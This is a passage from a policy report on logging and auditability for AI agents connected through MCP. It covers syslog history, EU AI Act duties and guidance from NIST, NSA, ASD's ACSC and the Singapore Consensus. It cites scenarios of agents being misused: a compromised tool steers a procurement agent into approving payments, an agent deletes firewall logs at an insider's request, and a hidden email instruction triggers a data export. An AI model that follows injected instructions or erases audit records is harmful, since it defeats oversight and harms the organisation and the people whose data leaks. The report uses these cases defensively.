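**Logging conventions are still changing.** If a regulator had copied OWASP's seven essential fields into law in 2025, companies would now have to record an obsolete session ID. ASD's ACSC and its partners list the immaturity of the relevant standards among the factors that increase the risk of using agents. Such changes are a strong argument against naming fields in legislation, but a weaker one against naming them in a versioned technical standard, which its maintainers can revise.

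Many authors of public MCP servers work unpaid. If the law required each author to keep logs for six months, some would have to run a storage system and take responsibility for strangers' personal data. Many would probably withdraw their servers instead.

A duty to produce a record is much less burdensome than a duty to keep one. MCP's Python SDK already creates traces by default, so good defaults in the libraries would meet most of the first duty, and the organisation that runs the server could store the results. But the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so nobody would update them to adopt better defaults or comply with a new rule. For those servers, the host has to make the record.

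Common logging can give false assurance, because records can be complete and correctly formatted but still misleading. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because the agent has a trusted identity, and this delays detection. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, and does so.

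Every entry in the procurement agent's log could pass a format check even if the log doesn't show who requested a payment. A standard is therefore riskier if auditors treat conformity as proof that a company can investigate what its agents did. They would learn more by choosing a real payment and asking the company to show who requested it.

**Surveillance of employees.** A log detailed enough to explain Priya's export also records what she typed to her assistant, when she typed it and which emails the assistant read. If a common schema put her ID on every call, a manager could compile a minute-by-minute account of her day with one search. This seems the most serious of the four objections, because improving the logs makes the problem worse.

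European law already limits such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man who was fired after his employer monitored his messages on an account he had set up for work. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. The EU AI Act also treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a company that used AI to rate its salespeople from their agents' logs could take on new legal duties.

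The same records can also protect an employee. Without a record of the hidden instruction in the email, Priya could not show that she hadn't ordered the export. A fair rule would limit who can read the log and for what purpose, and would let employees see the entries about them. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal that could help give employees this access, under which users would get a ledger of everything an agent did on their behalf.

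### How syslog half converged

Syslog, the source of MCP's eight log levels, shows how logs can become inconsistent when programs don't have to follow a standard. Eric Allman wrote it in the 1980s for the mail program Sendmail. Other programs adopted it without an agreed specification, and their messages gradually diverged. In August 2001, the IETF published RFC 3164, which described what programs were already sending. Timestamps in the format it described had no year or time zone.

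The IETF's replacement, RFC 5424, followed in March 2009 and added full timestamps and a section for structured data. Seventeen years later, the older format is still in use, and rsyslog, a common log collector on Linux, parses both by default.

Programs converged on the outer part of the message, such as the number that gives its severity. They didn't converge on its content. RFC 5424 lets a sender put a hyphen in place of any value it can't supply, so this is a valid message:

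```text
<14>1 - - - - - -
```

The 14 marks an informational message from an ordinary program, and the 1 is the format version. The hyphens take the place of the time, computer, program, process, message type and structured data. A collector would accept the entry even though an investigator would learn almost nothing from it.

The difference probably arose because collectors needed the severity to sort messages, whereas nothing stopped working if the rest was vague. MCP has a similar split. A server that follows the specification rejects a call whose `Mcp-Name` header doesn't match its body, so developers will get the header right, but no program fails when a log lacks the user's name.

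Syslog is an imperfect guide, because network equipment can stay in service for decades, while developers update MCP software often and mostly build it with a few shared SDKs. A good logging default in those SDKs could spread in months. But syslog's history is still evidence that publishing a standard may not be enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most specific legal duties on AI logging considered here, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it in their work. Companies outside the EU are also covered if they sell such systems there or if people in the EU use the output.

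Four articles matter most for logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on deployers.
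- Article 21 lets the authorities demand access to a provider's logs.

The duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's own control. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act does not specify a log format. It sets minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

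Companies have longer to prepare than they expected. The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

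Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads job applications through an MCP server, ranks the candidates, and writes a shortlist to the personnel database. This is a high-risk use, so the agent must produce logs, and the employer and the agent's developer must each keep the logs they control. Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough to cover the delay in the Medicare and Anthropic incidents. But Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to include each tool call's arguments. A developer might record only "shortlist updated" and claim to comply, and a regulator might disagree because that entry does little to help anyone identify a risk.

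Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools such as MCP servers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The exemption protects small authors, but it leaves the agent's developer to record what an open-source server does.

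A format could still become the norm through the Act's system of harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Providers may use other methods but have to justify them. The European draft that Smith connects to Article 12 could have this effect if the EU lists it.

Most of the agents in this report fall outside these duties. An assistant that cancels invoices or exports a customer list isn't high-risk. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it would probably have excluded Anthropic's test runs.

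The sales company still has a legal reason to keep good records. Under UK data protection law, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and must give the approximate number of people affected where possible. Without a record of the export's arguments or result, the company couldn't give that number. The law doesn't mention tool calls, but a company with poor logs would struggle to meet the deadline.

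### NIST, the cyber agencies and the Singapore Consensus

NIST's work is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026 it issued *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project on agents. The paper's areas of interest include linking an agent's actions to its identity and tracking where prompts and input data came from. Booth and colleagues also ask the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-resistant form, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation.

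The paper lists six standards or groups of standards that the project might use, including MCP and OAuth, the usual standard for granting software limited access to an account. They cover connecting, identifying and authorising agents, and none is a log format. The project also leaves out, for now, agents from untrusted outside sources, which is a sensible way to start but excludes the problem that Hugging Face faced.

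Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports over 600 formal responses. The centre has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" ("Super Intelligence") in place of "AI". The centre intends to produce a practice guide, which companies would not have to follow.

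The national cyber agencies have gone further in saying what to log. The NSA wants companies to record every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, add hashes of the results where feasible, and send the records to their SIEM. Recording exact parameters conflicts with Microsoft's advice to log redacted summaries by default.

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell developers to log by default, keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents, and record the results of tool use in a human-readable format. A clear English sentence would meet the last recommendation but could be hard to search. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, which would have stopped the agent in their firewall example. Both documents are non-binding advice, although a large customer could write either into a contract.

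Auditability is one of ten principles in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. They say developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, while organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer should keep the audit trail coherent, even across company boundaries. This is useful because it makes someone responsible for the gaps between organisations.

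Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The sources they quote support only part of this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, and Chinese guidance calls for operational logs of system and user activity, but none of the quoted passages mentions resistance to tampering. The baseline is better understood as a recommendation from well-informed people. The Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who describe it as a scientific document, not a policy one.

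| Document | Does it name a log format? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, and it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIST concept paper | No | No |
| NSA guidance on MCP | No | No |
| ASD's ACSC guidance on agents | Not in its advice to developers | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Not under its auditability principle | No |

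### Where a new rule would do most

Customers can act before any of these bodies does. A large company can require its suppliers by contract to return the trace ID, hand over records within a day, and take part in an annual drill. A company with 30 salespeople has little chance of getting those terms from a large email provider. The best reason for a small rule in MCP's core is that it would give the smaller customer the same trace ID without negotiation. The rule should cover only what a client can check in the response and leave the choice of log fields to OpenTelemetry, which can revise them more easily.

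Governments are better placed to deal with records that a company holds but doesn't read. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, a duty to search the logs of powerful agents for harm to outsiders, and to warn those affected within a fixed time, would probably have helped more than any agreed log format. It would also give companies a practical reason to keep logs they can search quickly. The duty would have to cover test runs as well as products, because test runs caused some of the worst incidents so far.
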